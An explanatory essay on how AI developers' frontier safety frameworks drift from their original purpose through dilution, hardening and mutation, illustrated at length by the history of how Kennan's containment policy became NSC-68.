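# How AI safety frameworks drift from their authors' intent during implementation

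## What is an AI safety framework, and what counts as drift?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will assess and limit the risk that those models contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack or a loss of human control over an AI system. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time). The first frameworks were voluntary, but the European Union and California have since built them into their rules, so regulators now consult them to see what a company has promised.

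Companies keep rewriting their safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gathered the public versions from all twelve developers that have published a framework, and counted nine from Anthropic, five from xAI and four from Google DeepMind. A revision can fix a rule that didn't work, but it can also move the framework away from its original purpose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without change logs and stated reasons.

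### What a framework contains

Most frameworks start from a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which further requirements apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research group that first proposed such policies, reproduces many of them. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI has two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the whole process without a human. The other common thresholds cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

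A company could define its limit directly in terms of risk, such as the yearly probability of an attack that kills a given number of people. That would be more principled, but nobody knows how to measure such a probability well, and companies have mostly avoided it. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

The company runs evaluations to find out how close a model is to a threshold. These range from sets of exam questions to trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. If testers make little effort, they will underestimate a strong model, so seven of the twelve frameworks include some commitment to draw out the model's full ability.

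Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards of two main kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its restrictions. Deployment measures stop users from getting dangerous help. The company can train the model to refuse, monitor requests, or limit who has access.

A model may cross a threshold before the safeguards are ready. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies use noncommittal phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as a pause, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve frameworks also cover accountability and their own revision.

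### One commitment, step by step

Many of these documents are built from if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place." Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

A safety framework begins by identifying a harm and how a model could contribute to it. For example, few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase the number who could try. The writers then name a tripwire, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

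Next, someone has to test for it. The ideal experiment would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which shows where novices get stuck and what advice helps them continue. The cheapest option, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is a set of questions much easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably cannot do the real task, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

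Because the tests are rough, the commitment should include a buffer, so that the "then" part applies once results suggest the model is near the tripwire. At that point the company may deploy the model only with safeguards that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A "red team" tries to break the safeguards on the deployed system, and they pass only if the team fails. A company that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice that probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

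People have to use judgement at nearly every step of this sequence, even though it looks mechanical. They decide what counts as a "substantial chance", which cheap test is good enough, how wide the buffer is and how long the red team gets. By deciding these things differently, a company could make the policy much weaker without changing a word of the commitment.

### From one company to twelve

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023. That version was the first framework of this kind from any company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by mid-2024.

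Governments pushed to make the practice general. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company that had not yet published a framework would do so, with thresholds ready before a summit in France in early 2025. Each framework would identify the risks the company would find intolerable unless it mitigated them. The signatories agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep risk below the threshold.

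Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu, are not on that list. Zhu still counted twelve frameworks in September 2026.

### Drift and its kinds

Drift, in the broad sense that suits these documents, is a growing gap between a policy's recorded purpose and what the policy requires or does. Learning also changes a policy, but it uses new evidence to make the policy serve its recorded purpose better. The amount of change doesn't show whether a policy has drifted or learning has occurred.

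An invented company, Alder, illustrates the difference. Its first framework states a purpose, which is that no Alder model should give a novice usable help with a biological weapon. It also sets a rule that outside biologists will spend two weeks before each release giving the model a written exam, and that Alder will hold back any model that does too well.

Suppose a laboratory trial then shows that models with poor exam results can still coach a novice through bench work, and Alder replaces the exam with the trial. Alder has dropped one of its commitments, but this counts as learning because the change serves the framework's purpose better.

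Suppose instead that "will examine" becomes "will seek to examine, where practicable". Nothing in the evidence justified this change, and Alder can now skip the exam whenever it is busy. This is dilution, a form of drift in which commitments become weaker, vaguer or optional.

Hardening is drift in which a provisional idea becomes a fixed rule or procedure that stays in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. It is less obvious, because everyone may be following the rule exactly. Alder's two-week exam period was a guess, made when models only answered questions. Its newer models carry out long projects unaided, and the biologists say they need two months to examine them. But the release checklist still specifies a two-week exam, and staff keep following it.

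In mutation, people keep using a term, but its purpose changes. Alder still holds a "biosecurity review" before each release, but the reviewers now spend the two weeks checking for answers that might embarrass the company in the press.

### The narrower sense in political science

Political scientists define drift more narrowly. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that most American social programmes had survived attempts to cut them but covered less and less of the risk people faced. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, reserve "policy drift" for cases like this, where the formal rule and its interpretation stay the same but the results change because circumstances have changed. A standard example is a minimum wage with no link to inflation, which buys less every year though no legislator votes to cut it. Policy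 drift can happen without anyone acting, although the people who gain from it often work to block an update.

Safety frameworks are also open to policy drift. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If the whole industry becomes more dangerous, that standard weakens even though its wording stays the same. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological help is partly protected from the related problem of a shifting baseline, because it compares the model with the tools available in 2021.

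Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* lists policy drift as one of four modes of gradual change, following earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen. The last column below is invented.

| Mode | What happens to the old rule | Mahoney and Thelen's example | In a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | It goes, and a new rule replaces it | Market institutions overtaking state-controlled ones in China | A company scraps its own thresholds and adopts an industry standard |
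| Layering | It stays, with new rules beside it | A voucher option within an existing school system | A second compliance document, with its own definitions, joins the first |
| Drift | It stays, while the world around it changes | Japanese electoral districts that politicians left alone as people moved to the cities | Tests still apply only to public releases, while a company comes to run its strongest models in-house |
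| Conversion | It stays, and people put it to a new use | The YMCA's move from a religious mission to community work | Staff use threshold tests mainly to advertise how capable a model is |

This scheme classifies changes by what happens to the rule, while dilution, hardening and mutation classify them by what happens to its purpose, so the categories don't match one to one. Displacement can be learning or dilution, depending on the new rule. Mutation is close to conversion. Hardening often looks like policy drift to the people involved, but it can also involve writing a new, stricter procedure, which policy drift by definition does not.

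The political scientists' version has the advantage of making predictions. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering and drift where many people can block a change, and displacement or conversion where few can. Conversion is more likely than displacement when the rules leave a lot of room for interpretation. A company revising its own voluntary framework needs nobody else's permission, and the "as appropriate" language leaves plenty of room for interpretation. So the theory suggests conversion, in which the wording stays the same but people apply it differently. That is only a guess from theory, and a determined board or safety team could still block changes.

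Reinterpretation can also strengthen a rule, so whether a policy has drifted from its purpose is a separate question from whether the drift was bad. In 1964 the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in a compromise that left it extremely weak, more or less deliberately. Officials and civil rights groups then brought cases to the courts, whose broad interpretations produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This was drift from the 1964 compromise, but many people would call it an improvement.

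### Whose intent?

Drift can only be measured against a purpose, and policies rarely have one author with one purpose. Mahoney and Thelen describe "ambiguous compromises", in which people agree on a rule while wanting different things from it. Often that is the only way to get a rule at all. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), quoted in Hudson's *Political Implementation*, call ambiguity "often essential" in public policy because each member of a coalition must be able to declare victory for their own reasons. That ambiguity leaves the people who later carry out the policy room to interpret it.

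If-then commitments had this quality from the start, and their advocates considered it a strength. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents them as a compromise between people who think dangerous capabilities may be imminent and people who think they are very far off, if they ever come. The first group could expect important safeguards soon, while the second could expect to do little more than run some tests. Both could sign in good faith, but if the expensive safeguards are later required, some of the second group may sincerely feel that they never agreed to them.

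Vague wording also leads to disputes about what a framework promised. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), people disagreed about how strong that commitment had ever been. Part of the disagreement was over a sentence in Karnofsky's primer about delaying deployment or development "if needed", which can be read as a stronger or weaker commitment. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his essay defending the change, one commenter granted that the sentence did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange if it implicitly meant "unless others are not delaying either". Another pointed out that Karnofsky discusses escape clauses in the primer and puts his hopes in government policy.

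It is also hard to establish intent from later recollections. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky restated the goals of 2023 and asked readers to treat this as his thinking alone. The caveat was fair, because he had worked on the idea with METR but was not at Anthropic when the company made its commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His account is good evidence of what one originator remembers in 2026 about his goals in 2023, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic meant.

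### A test that does not require mind-reading

A more modest approach is to judge drift from the record rather than from what the authors privately wanted. This means checking what purpose they recorded at the time, what has changed since, and whether the change serves that purpose better, given the evidence available when they made it.

The best sources for a policy's purpose are its own statement of aims, the announcement that came with it, and any surviving drafts or minutes. Later recollections can help to interpret these but should not override them. If the record shows two purposes, a change should be judged against both. The policy in Karnofsky's example is meant both to contain the spread of weapons expertise and to spare harmless models from costly safeguards. A revision that raises the tripwire might serve the second purpose and damage the first, in which case an accurate verdict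 would include both effects.

It helps to look for changes one commitment at a time. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose, or what consequence follows. Changing "must" to "may" is therefore material, unlike a punctuation fix. Comparing texts will miss policy drift and conversion, so someone also has to check whether practice or the world has changed while the wording stayed the same, which is much harder to show. In *Reassessing Policy Drift*, Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) raise the same problem in social policy, where inaction is difficult to see and the concept is therefore demanding for researchers to apply.

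The third question has to be about the evidence available when the change was made. Otherwise every revision that turned out badly would count as drift, and every lucky one as learning. Replacing the exam was still learning even if Alder's laboratory trial later proves misleading, and loosening the rule without evidence would still be dilution even if no disaster followed. Companies often give no reason for a change, in which case an outsider may be able to establish only that a commitment got weaker, not whether that was dilution or learning.

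The test works best where the authors left extensive written records, including their arguments with one another. The American officials who turned George Kennan's idea of containing the Soviet Union into a military programme left such records.

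## How did containment turn into NSC-68?

Containment was the American policy of stopping the Soviet Union from extending its control over other countries, without going to war with it. George Kennan, a diplomat, supplied the reasoning and the name in 1946 and 1947. NSC-68 was a top-secret report written in April 1950 for the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign affairs. It reaffirmed containment and called for a large, rapid military build-up. Within a year the defence budget had more than tripled.

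*NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew, 1994) reprints most of the official papers, so the change is unusually easy to follow. Paul Nitze led the drafting of the report, so he had a stake in the account he gives in his 1993 lecture, which is included in the book. The official papers sometimes contradict him.

### The telegram and the article

In February 1946 the State Department received the "Long Telegram", *The Charge in the Soviet Union (Kennan) to the Secretary of State* (Kennan, 1946). Kennan was in charge of the American embassy in Moscow, and the department had asked him to explain Soviet behaviour. He argued that Soviet hostility had little to do with what foreigners did. Russian rulers had always sensed that their form of government was archaic and fragile, and they feared contact between their people and the West. Marxism gave Soviet leaders a justification for that fear and for their dictatorship.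 They would therefore keep pressing outwards, whatever assurances other governments offered. Kennan also thought their premises were false, since capitalist and socialist states could coexist.

The *Long Telegram*, which Kennan (1946) sent to James Byrnes, the secretary of state, ends with his advice. It describes Soviet power as "neither schematic nor adventuristic", meaning that it followed no fixed plan and took no unnecessary risks. Kennan was convinced that the United States could solve the problem "without recourse to any general military conflict". But he also called Soviet power "highly sensitive to logic of force", and added that a country with enough force, and an evident readiness to use it, would rarely have to use it (reproduced in Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*). Officials who wanted a bigger army and officials who wanted patient diplomacy could both have quoted this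 passage in good faith.

The telegram hardened attitudes in Washington but did not settle policy. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), the Truman administration kept wavering between confrontation and collaboration through 1946.

In July 1947 *Foreign Affairs* published an article by "X", a pseudonym for Kennan, who had just become the first director of the Policy Planning Staff, a small State Department office for long-range policy. His name leaked quickly. American Foreign Relations' *Kennan's public statement of containment* explains that readers took the essay for official policy because of his job, and because it seemed to justify a recent bold turn in American policy, President Truman's promise to consider aid for any country resisting aggression or intimidation. Kennan's other speeches and reports from the 1940s sometimes differed considerably from the essay, but the public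 had access only to the essay.

Kennan (1947) argued in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* that Soviet leaders needed a foreign enemy to justify their dictatorship. Their ideology also taught them that capitalism would collapse by itself, so they were in no hurry and could retreat before superior force without embarrassment. He thought a steady policy might outlast them, though a single defeat would not discourage them. The Soviet population was exhausted, the economy was lopsided, and nobody knew how power would pass to a successor when Stalin died. Kennan expected Soviet power to break up or gradually mellow if the West could hold it in check for ten to fifteen years. He warned that bluster would only get in the way, and that American demands should leave Moscow room to comply without losing much prestige.

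Most of the later trouble came from the word "counter-force", which Kennan never defined and which could have meant an army division, a loan or a broadcast. He wrote that the West could contain Soviet pressure by the "adroit and vigilant application of counter-force" at constantly shifting geographical and political points. Further on he called for "unalterable counter-force at every point" where the Russians encroached on the interests of a peaceful world.

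The context favours the peaceful reading. Kennan gave no figures for troops or weapons, and he spent his last pages on how well the United States managed its own affairs. He thought that even if the country merely avoided a depression, this would have deep repercussions among communists everywhere. The phrase "at every point" is harder to reconcile with that reading, because it sets no geographical limit.

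### Lippmann's objection

Walter Lippmann, the most influential American columnist of the time, answered with a series of columns in the autumn of 1947 and collected them in a short book, *The Cold War*. He read counter-force as largely military, took "every point" literally, and called the resulting policy a "strategic monstrosity".

Lippmann argued that if the United States had to respond at constantly shifting points, Moscow would choose the time and place of every contest. A president would need money and troops in advance, without waiting for Congress to debate each case, and the American constitution did not provide for that. The United States had no strong allies along much of the Soviet border, so it would have to recruit and subsidise weak client governments, then either back them whatever they did or abandon them. Lippmann thought the real problem was the Soviet army in the middle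 of Europe, and he wanted to negotiate the withdrawal of all the occupying armies from the continent.

Kennan agreed with much of this. In his *Memoirs: 1925–1950* (1967), he described writing Lippmann a long reply from a hospital bed in April 1948 and never sending it. He mainly objected that Lippmann had got his views wrong. Lippmann had held him responsible for the sweeping side of Truman's promise, which Kennan had opposed, and had then recommended as a better model the Marshall Plan, the programme of economic aid to Europe that Kennan's own staff had helped to design. Kennan, too, thought the United States did not need to resist everywhere. By late 1948 he was proposing that the occupying armies leave most of Germany.

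A prominent critic pointed out the dangerous reading within months of publication. Kennan privately rejected that reading, but he was a serving official and published no correction.

### What Kennan's planners wrote

Inside the government he was more definite. In the memoirs he recalled telling audiences in those years that only five regions could produce modern military strength in quantity: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley with its neighbouring industrial areas, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only one was in communist hands, and containment had the finite task of keeping it that way. *NSC 68*, an encyclopedia entry, likewise lists Western Europe, Germany and Japan as the areas he considered vital, and reports that he warned against over-commitment elsewhere. He meant containment to rely mainly on political and economic measures and to use military force sparingly.

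The paper NSC 20/4 is the closest thing to an official version of Kennan's thinking. In May 1948 Truman told his secretary of defence, James Forrestal, to keep the military budget for fiscal year 1950, which began in July 1949, under $15 billion. A month later the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Forrestal began to doubt that the ceiling was safe, and asked the National Security Council for a statement of the country's risks and objectives. Kennan's staff wrote most of NSC 20/4 in response, and Truman approved its conclusions on 24 November 1948.

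NSC 20/4 named world domination as the Soviet leaders' ultimate objective and estimated that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. But it distinguished capabilities from intentions. It judged that Soviet leaders were probably not planning a deliberate war, and that defensive considerations explained much of what they were doing at the time. It recommended that the United States pursue its aims by "methods short of war" and maintain a level of military readiness that it could sustain for as long as necessary. It also listed "inadequate or excessive armament" among the things that could weaken the country.

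The following week Forrestal, the defence secretary, cited the sentence about readiness and asked for $16.9 billion. He was already using containment to argue for a larger budget, but Truman, who had talked during his election campaign of cutting defence to between $5 billion and $7 billion, refused.

### A new director and a new question

Two shocks followed in 1949. In September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than the United States had forecast, and by the end of the year communists controlled mainland China. On 1 January 1950 Nitze replaced Kennan as head of the Policy Planning Staff. Kennan's approach had conflicted with that of Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, who preferred to respond to the Soviet Union by building up American military strength.

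On 31 January Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue and told Acheson and the new defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to re-examine the country's objectives in the light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". Forrestal had asked in 1948 for a general statement of risks and aims, but Truman asked about Soviet weapons, so the answer was always likely to begin with them.

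The task went to a group from the State and Defense departments, led by Nitze. The group had ten members, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. It first met on 8 February and was circulating a draft by 23 February.

Kennan, who was still in the department as an adviser, disagreed with the premise. In a memorandum to Acheson dated 17 February, he argued that the Cold War had taken no sudden turn against the United States, because the communist victory in China had been coming for a long time and the Soviet bomb added nothing fundamental. The memorandum is better evidence of his position than anything he wrote in retirement, because he wrote it while Nitze's group was drafting NSC-68.

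He and Charles Bohlen, the department's other leading Soviet specialist, also objected to how the drafts described Soviet aims. Bohlen thought the Soviet leaders wanted first to keep power at home, then to keep control of the satellite states, and only then to expand. In Nitze and Drew, Nitze recalls that he changed the wording to fit their judgement more closely but never satisfied them. The final text shows why. It follows Bohlen's order in saying that the Soviet leaders sought to secure their absolute power, first at home and second in the areas they already controlled. But the next sentence says that "in the minds of the Soviet leaders, however," this required "the dynamic extension of their authority", which undid the ranking by making expansion necessary to the first two aims.

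### What Nitze's group changed

| | Kennan and his staff, 1946–48 | NSC-68, 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | A few industrial regions in his planning, but "at every point" in the "X" article | "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere" |
| Threat | "neither schematic nor adventuristic" | "inescapably militant" |
| Means | "methods short of war" | Containment without superior military strength is "no more than a policy of bluff" |
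| Negotiation | "leave the way open for a compliance" that spares Soviet prestige | For some time, an offer of a general settlement "could be only a tactic" |
| Money | A danger in "inadequate or excessive armament" | "Budgetary considerations will need to be subordinated" |

NSC-68 illustrated its view of American interests with Czechoslovakia, where communists had seized full power in 1948. It acknowledged that the country's material resources were already at Soviet disposal before then, but described the loss on "the intangible scale of values" as worse. If the fall of any free government is a defeat, whatever its factories produce, then a list of vital regions is useless. This view breaks clearly with Kennan's planning, but less clearly with the "X" article.

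NSC-68 changed the treatment of the threat by calculating the damage a Soviet attack could do, regardless of whether Soviet leaders wanted to attack. Intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. Under a planning estimate, 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs would reach their targets. Two hundred bombs therefore meant about a hundred explosions on American targets, enough to damage the country seriously, and NSC-68 called the day the stockpile reached that size a "critical date".

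NSC-68 gave 1954 as the year when danger would become acute if the United States did nothing. Nitze later complained that people misread this as a prediction of war in that year, and the text supports him. But the date still gave American planners a timetable, though Kennan had described an opponent without one. Some of the figures behind it were also wrong. NSC-68 relied on a report of 175 combat-capable Soviet divisions. Intelligence officers later found that a third were at full strength, a third were at half strength, and the rest had little more than a skeleton staff.

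NSC-68 did not dispute Kennan's judgement that the Soviet Union was much the weaker side. It put Soviet national product at $65 billion, against $250 billion for the United States. But Nitze's group worried about mobilisation, because the Soviet Union spent 13.8 per cent of its resources on defence and the United States 6.5 per cent, which left most of the American advantage unused. The group therefore wanted to start building, whereas Kennan had seen Soviet weakness as a reason to be patient.

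NSC-68 defined containment in terms Kennan could have accepted, as blocking Soviet expansion, exposing Soviet pretensions, bringing about a retreat of Soviet control and encouraging change within the system, all by means short of war. It argued that the United States had failed to carry this out, partly because its military strength had declined relative to the Soviet Union's. It considered four courses: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of the free world's political, economic and military strength. After rejecting the first three, it set out an eleven-part programme that also included psychological warfare, covert support for revolts in Soviet satellites, civil defence and higher taxes. The programme gave military spending and military aid priority over economic aid, proposing a "substantial increase" in each of the first two and "some increase" in the third.

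Much of the new money would have to buy conventional forces. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs, an American threat to use them first would become less believable. Nitze's group expected the net benefit of nuclear weapons to fall towards zero in the long run. Even so, they rejected a promise never to use the bomb first, because they thought it would look like an admission of weakness while Western armies were so small. In a memorandum that January, Kennan had argued for moving towards such a promise.

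NSC 20/4 treated overspending as a danger to national security in its own right. NSC-68 argued that the economy could bear far more. About 4.75 million Americans were out of work in March 1950. Between 1939 and 1944, personal consumption had risen by about a fifth, even though the government was taking at least $60 billion more in resources for the war. A build-up might therefore pay for itself out of growth. Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Nitze that the country could sustain a defence budget of $40 billion if it raised taxes and controlled scarce materials.

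NSC-68 nevertheless copied the objectives of NSC 20/4 into its conclusions word for word, including the warning about excessive armament, and declared them still valid. It found fault with "current programs and plans", not with the aims. Nitze cited this in 1993 as proof that his group had made no sharp departure. Drift is hard to measure against a recorded purpose in this case, because the purpose stayed the same while the judgements that gave it practical meaning changed. Historians still disagree over whether to call the result a distortion.

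### The missing price

NSC-68 contained no cost estimate. Nitze privately expected the programme to need about $40 billion a year for four or five years, roughly three times the existing military budget. Acheson told him to leave the figure out because he believed the government should decide on its policy first and deal with implementation separately.

The omission was also convenient. Johnson had promised Truman that he would hold the military budget to about $13 billion, and he regarded the exercise as a conspiracy between the State Department and the armed services to break his ceiling. He ordered all contact between the two to go through his office, and when Nitze tried to brief him on 22 March, he refused to sit through it. The generals and admirals were so used to the ceiling that they first asked for only a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and some ships. An increase of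 more than $5 billion was, in Nitze's words, "beyond their imaginations". Johnson eventually signed because Acheson, the three service secretaries and all the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already endorsed the report, though none of them had endorsed a spending figure. Their agreement was a good example of what Mahoney and Thelen call an ambiguous compromise.

Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" until the president could make a decision and have it carried out. Nitze denied that the report was advocacy and remembered it as a thorough, secret assessment for a few policymakers. The minutes that Nitze and Drew quote count against him. In March 1950 he told colleagues that they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", and the group discussed having outsiders restate the text for the public in "Hemingway sentences".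 The aim of overcoming resistance probably explains some of the report's prose, since a contest between freedom and "the slave state" served that aim better than Bohlen's distinctions did.

Truman received the report on 7 April but did not approve it. On 12 April he sent it to the National Security Council and asked for "a clearer indication of the programs" and their probable cost. He also brought the budget director and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers into the discussion. Similar scrutiny had stopped Forrestal in 1948. A committee started work on 2 May with a deadline of 1 August. Participants later described considerable opposition to the likely spending.

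On 24 June, Washington time, North Korea invaded South Korea. The attack made the report's description of the threat look realistic to the administration, and internal opposition gave way. Nobody can know what Truman would have approved without the invasion.

The costed version, NSC-68/1, came on 21 September. It put the whole programme at $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953. It also recorded that the Defense Department had narrowed the policy. The April text called for the power to defeat Soviet-directed attacks "of a limited or total character". If this meant winning in any theatre the Soviet Union might choose, without attacking Russia itself, the proposed forces could not do it, even with several times the old budget. The department had instead costed an initial defence of the Western Hemisphere and essential allied areas, especially Europe, along with a minimum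 base for mobilisation. NSC-68/1 also warned that trying to defeat large attacks around the Soviet border could dissipate American strength without ever engaging the Soviet Union, much as Lippmann had said three years before.

On 30 September Truman approved the conclusions of NSC-68 as policy for the next four or five years and put off a decision on NSC-68/1. He had adopted the policy without deciding how much to spend on it, as Acheson had wanted in the spring.

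Then in November Chinese armies drove the American and United Nations forces back from the northern border of Korea. The Defense Department, now under George Marshall, brought its 1954 force targets forward to June 1952. The next version, NSC-68/3 of 8 December, has a cost table for five fiscal years with figures for foreign aid, civil defence, stockpiling and internal security. The row for the American armed forces is empty, with a note that the Defense Department would supply the numbers. Marshall sent a revised military programme on 14 December, still without costs. Truman approved the package that day as "a working guide for the urgent purpose of making an immediate start", and asked for ways to speed it up.

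In an appendix, Keyserling gave the only broad estimate of the total. He expected national security spending to peak in the first half of 1952 at an annual rate of about $70 billion, a quarter of national output. He described this as about halfway between "business as usual" and a really large-scale effort. The government had worried about the economic effects of excessive armament two years earlier, but its chief economist was now pointing out how much more the country could afford.

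### What the government spent

The White House originally asked for $13.5 billion for defense in fiscal 1951. The final figure was $48.2 billion, an increase of 257 per cent, according to the historian John Lewis Gaddis in *Strategies of Containment*. Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950) gives a larger jump, from under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to over $60 billion in 1951, but the $60 billion figure is probably the request for fiscal 1952, which Congress considered during 1951.

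These are sums the government requested or authorised. Actual spending rose more slowly, because troops take time to train and weapons take time to build. The historical tables of the Office of Management and Budget give these totals for national defence:

| Fiscal year | Spending on national defence |
|---|---|
| 1950 | $13.7 billion |
| 1951 | $23.6 billion |
| 1952 | $46.1 billion |
| 1953 | $52.8 billion |
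| 1955 | $42.7 billion |

Much of the increase paid for the war in Korea, so the effect of the war is hard to separate from that of NSC-68. NSC-68/1 describes the first emergency programmes as serving both the war and the long-term build-up. The figure for 1955 is more telling because the country was still spending three times as much as in 1950, even though the fighting had been over for two years and President Eisenhower had reviewed the whole strategy.

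### Kennan's complaints

In his 1967 memoirs, Kennan blamed himself for part of this and listed three faults in the "X" article. He had left out the Soviet satellites in Eastern Europe. He had failed to make clear that he meant the political containment of a political threat, and he admitted that his language "was at best ambiguous", a phrase Carpenter also quotes in *Excerpt from "American Diplomacy"*. And he had not distinguished vital regions from the rest. He compared himself to a man who accidentally loosens a boulder at the top of a cliff and can only watch the damage it does in the valley.

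Kennan was writing twenty years after the article, during the Vietnam War, when he had good reason to distance himself from a global military policy. His work in government broadly supports his claims about geography and the primacy of political means. His suggestion that force was foreign to the original idea has less support, because his own telegram referred to the "logic of force" and NSC 20/4 called for military readiness.

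Kennan returned to containment in "Containment Then and Now", a 1987 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that in 1946 he had seen an ideological and political threat from the Soviet Union, but no danger of a military attack on the West. By 1987 he thought the arms race needed containing more than the Soviet Union did.

In a 1994 *New York Times* article, Kennan also complained that the United States and its allies had no interest in negotiating and wanted something close to unconditional surrender over the future of Europe. He had always expected containment to lead to negotiation once the West had shown that it would hold firm. NSC-68 had explicitly ruled out unconditional surrender as an aim in war. For peacetime, it said that a general settlement could "only record the progress" that the free world had already made.

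## Did NSC-68 distort containment or adapt it?

The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an American foreign-policy group, presents NSC-68 as both a continuation of containment and a break with it. The group calls the document an update of the policies that followed the Long Telegram, then says it fundamentally reoriented American strategy.

The best-known argument on the subject is a 1980 exchange in the journal *International Security* between the historian John Lewis Gaddis and Nitze. The government had declassified NSC-68 five years earlier, so scholars could now compare it with Kennan's papers. Nitze had a current reason to defend the report as well as a personal one, because he had recently campaigned against an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union.

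### Gaddis's case for distortion

Gaddis defines grand strategy in *Grand strategies in the Cold War* as "the calculated use of available means in the pursuit of desired ends". Means are limited, so a government has to decide which interests matter most before it decides which threats to resist. Kennan did this by asking which regions could produce modern military strength. A Soviet gain anywhere else was unwelcome but tolerable.

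Gaddis argued that NSC-68 reversed the order: Nitze's group began with the Soviet threat and treated whatever it touched as an American interest, which in effect let Soviet leaders decide what those interests were. The group could do this because it had also stopped treating means as fixed. If economic growth can pay for a build-up, the government doesn't have to choose between regions. In *Strategies of Containment*, Gaddis added that this defeated the report's own purpose. Nitze wanted more money so that the country could defend the interests it already had, but if threats define interests, the interests grow along with the budget and the country never has enough money to defend them all.

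The weak point in this argument is Kennan's list of regions, which the government never formally adopted. *NSC 20/4* (1948), the National Security Council paper that Truman approved, called Soviet domination of "the potential power of Eurasia" unacceptable. That limit is based on power, as Kennan wanted, but it is much looser than his list of a few industrial regions.

Gaddis's argument about means is stronger. NSC 20/4 told officials to avoid "permanently impairing our economy", and a 1949 National Security Council staff draft, *Measures Required To Achieve U.S. Objectives With Respect to the USSR*, repeated the caution in its first paragraph. Nitze knew that his colleagues still cared about this limit. James Graham Wilson's biography, *America's Cold Warrior* (2024), quotes him recalling at a 1953 seminar that the group had had about $50 billion a year in mind. If NSC-68 had included that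 figure, he said, "we never would have gotten the concurrences". Forty years later he attributed the omission to Acheson's wish to settle policy before cost, but his earlier explanation is more believable because it is less flattering to him.

### Nitze's case for adaptation

Nitze argued that NSC-68 pursued the same aims under changed circumstances. Its conclusions, which the historian KC Johnson reprints, describe the Soviet threat as "of the same character" as in NSC 20/4, but greatly intensified. NSC 20/4 had called for military readiness but did not specify how much, so the government could increase it greatly and still pursue the same objectives. In the lecture reprinted in Nitze and Drew, he acknowledged that NSC-68 required much more effort and put more emphasis on American military strength, where the government had relied mainly on economic aid. He thought Soviet advances since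 1948 justified both changes.

The argument therefore depends on how much had really changed, and the three events that Nitze's defenders usually cite do not support it equally.

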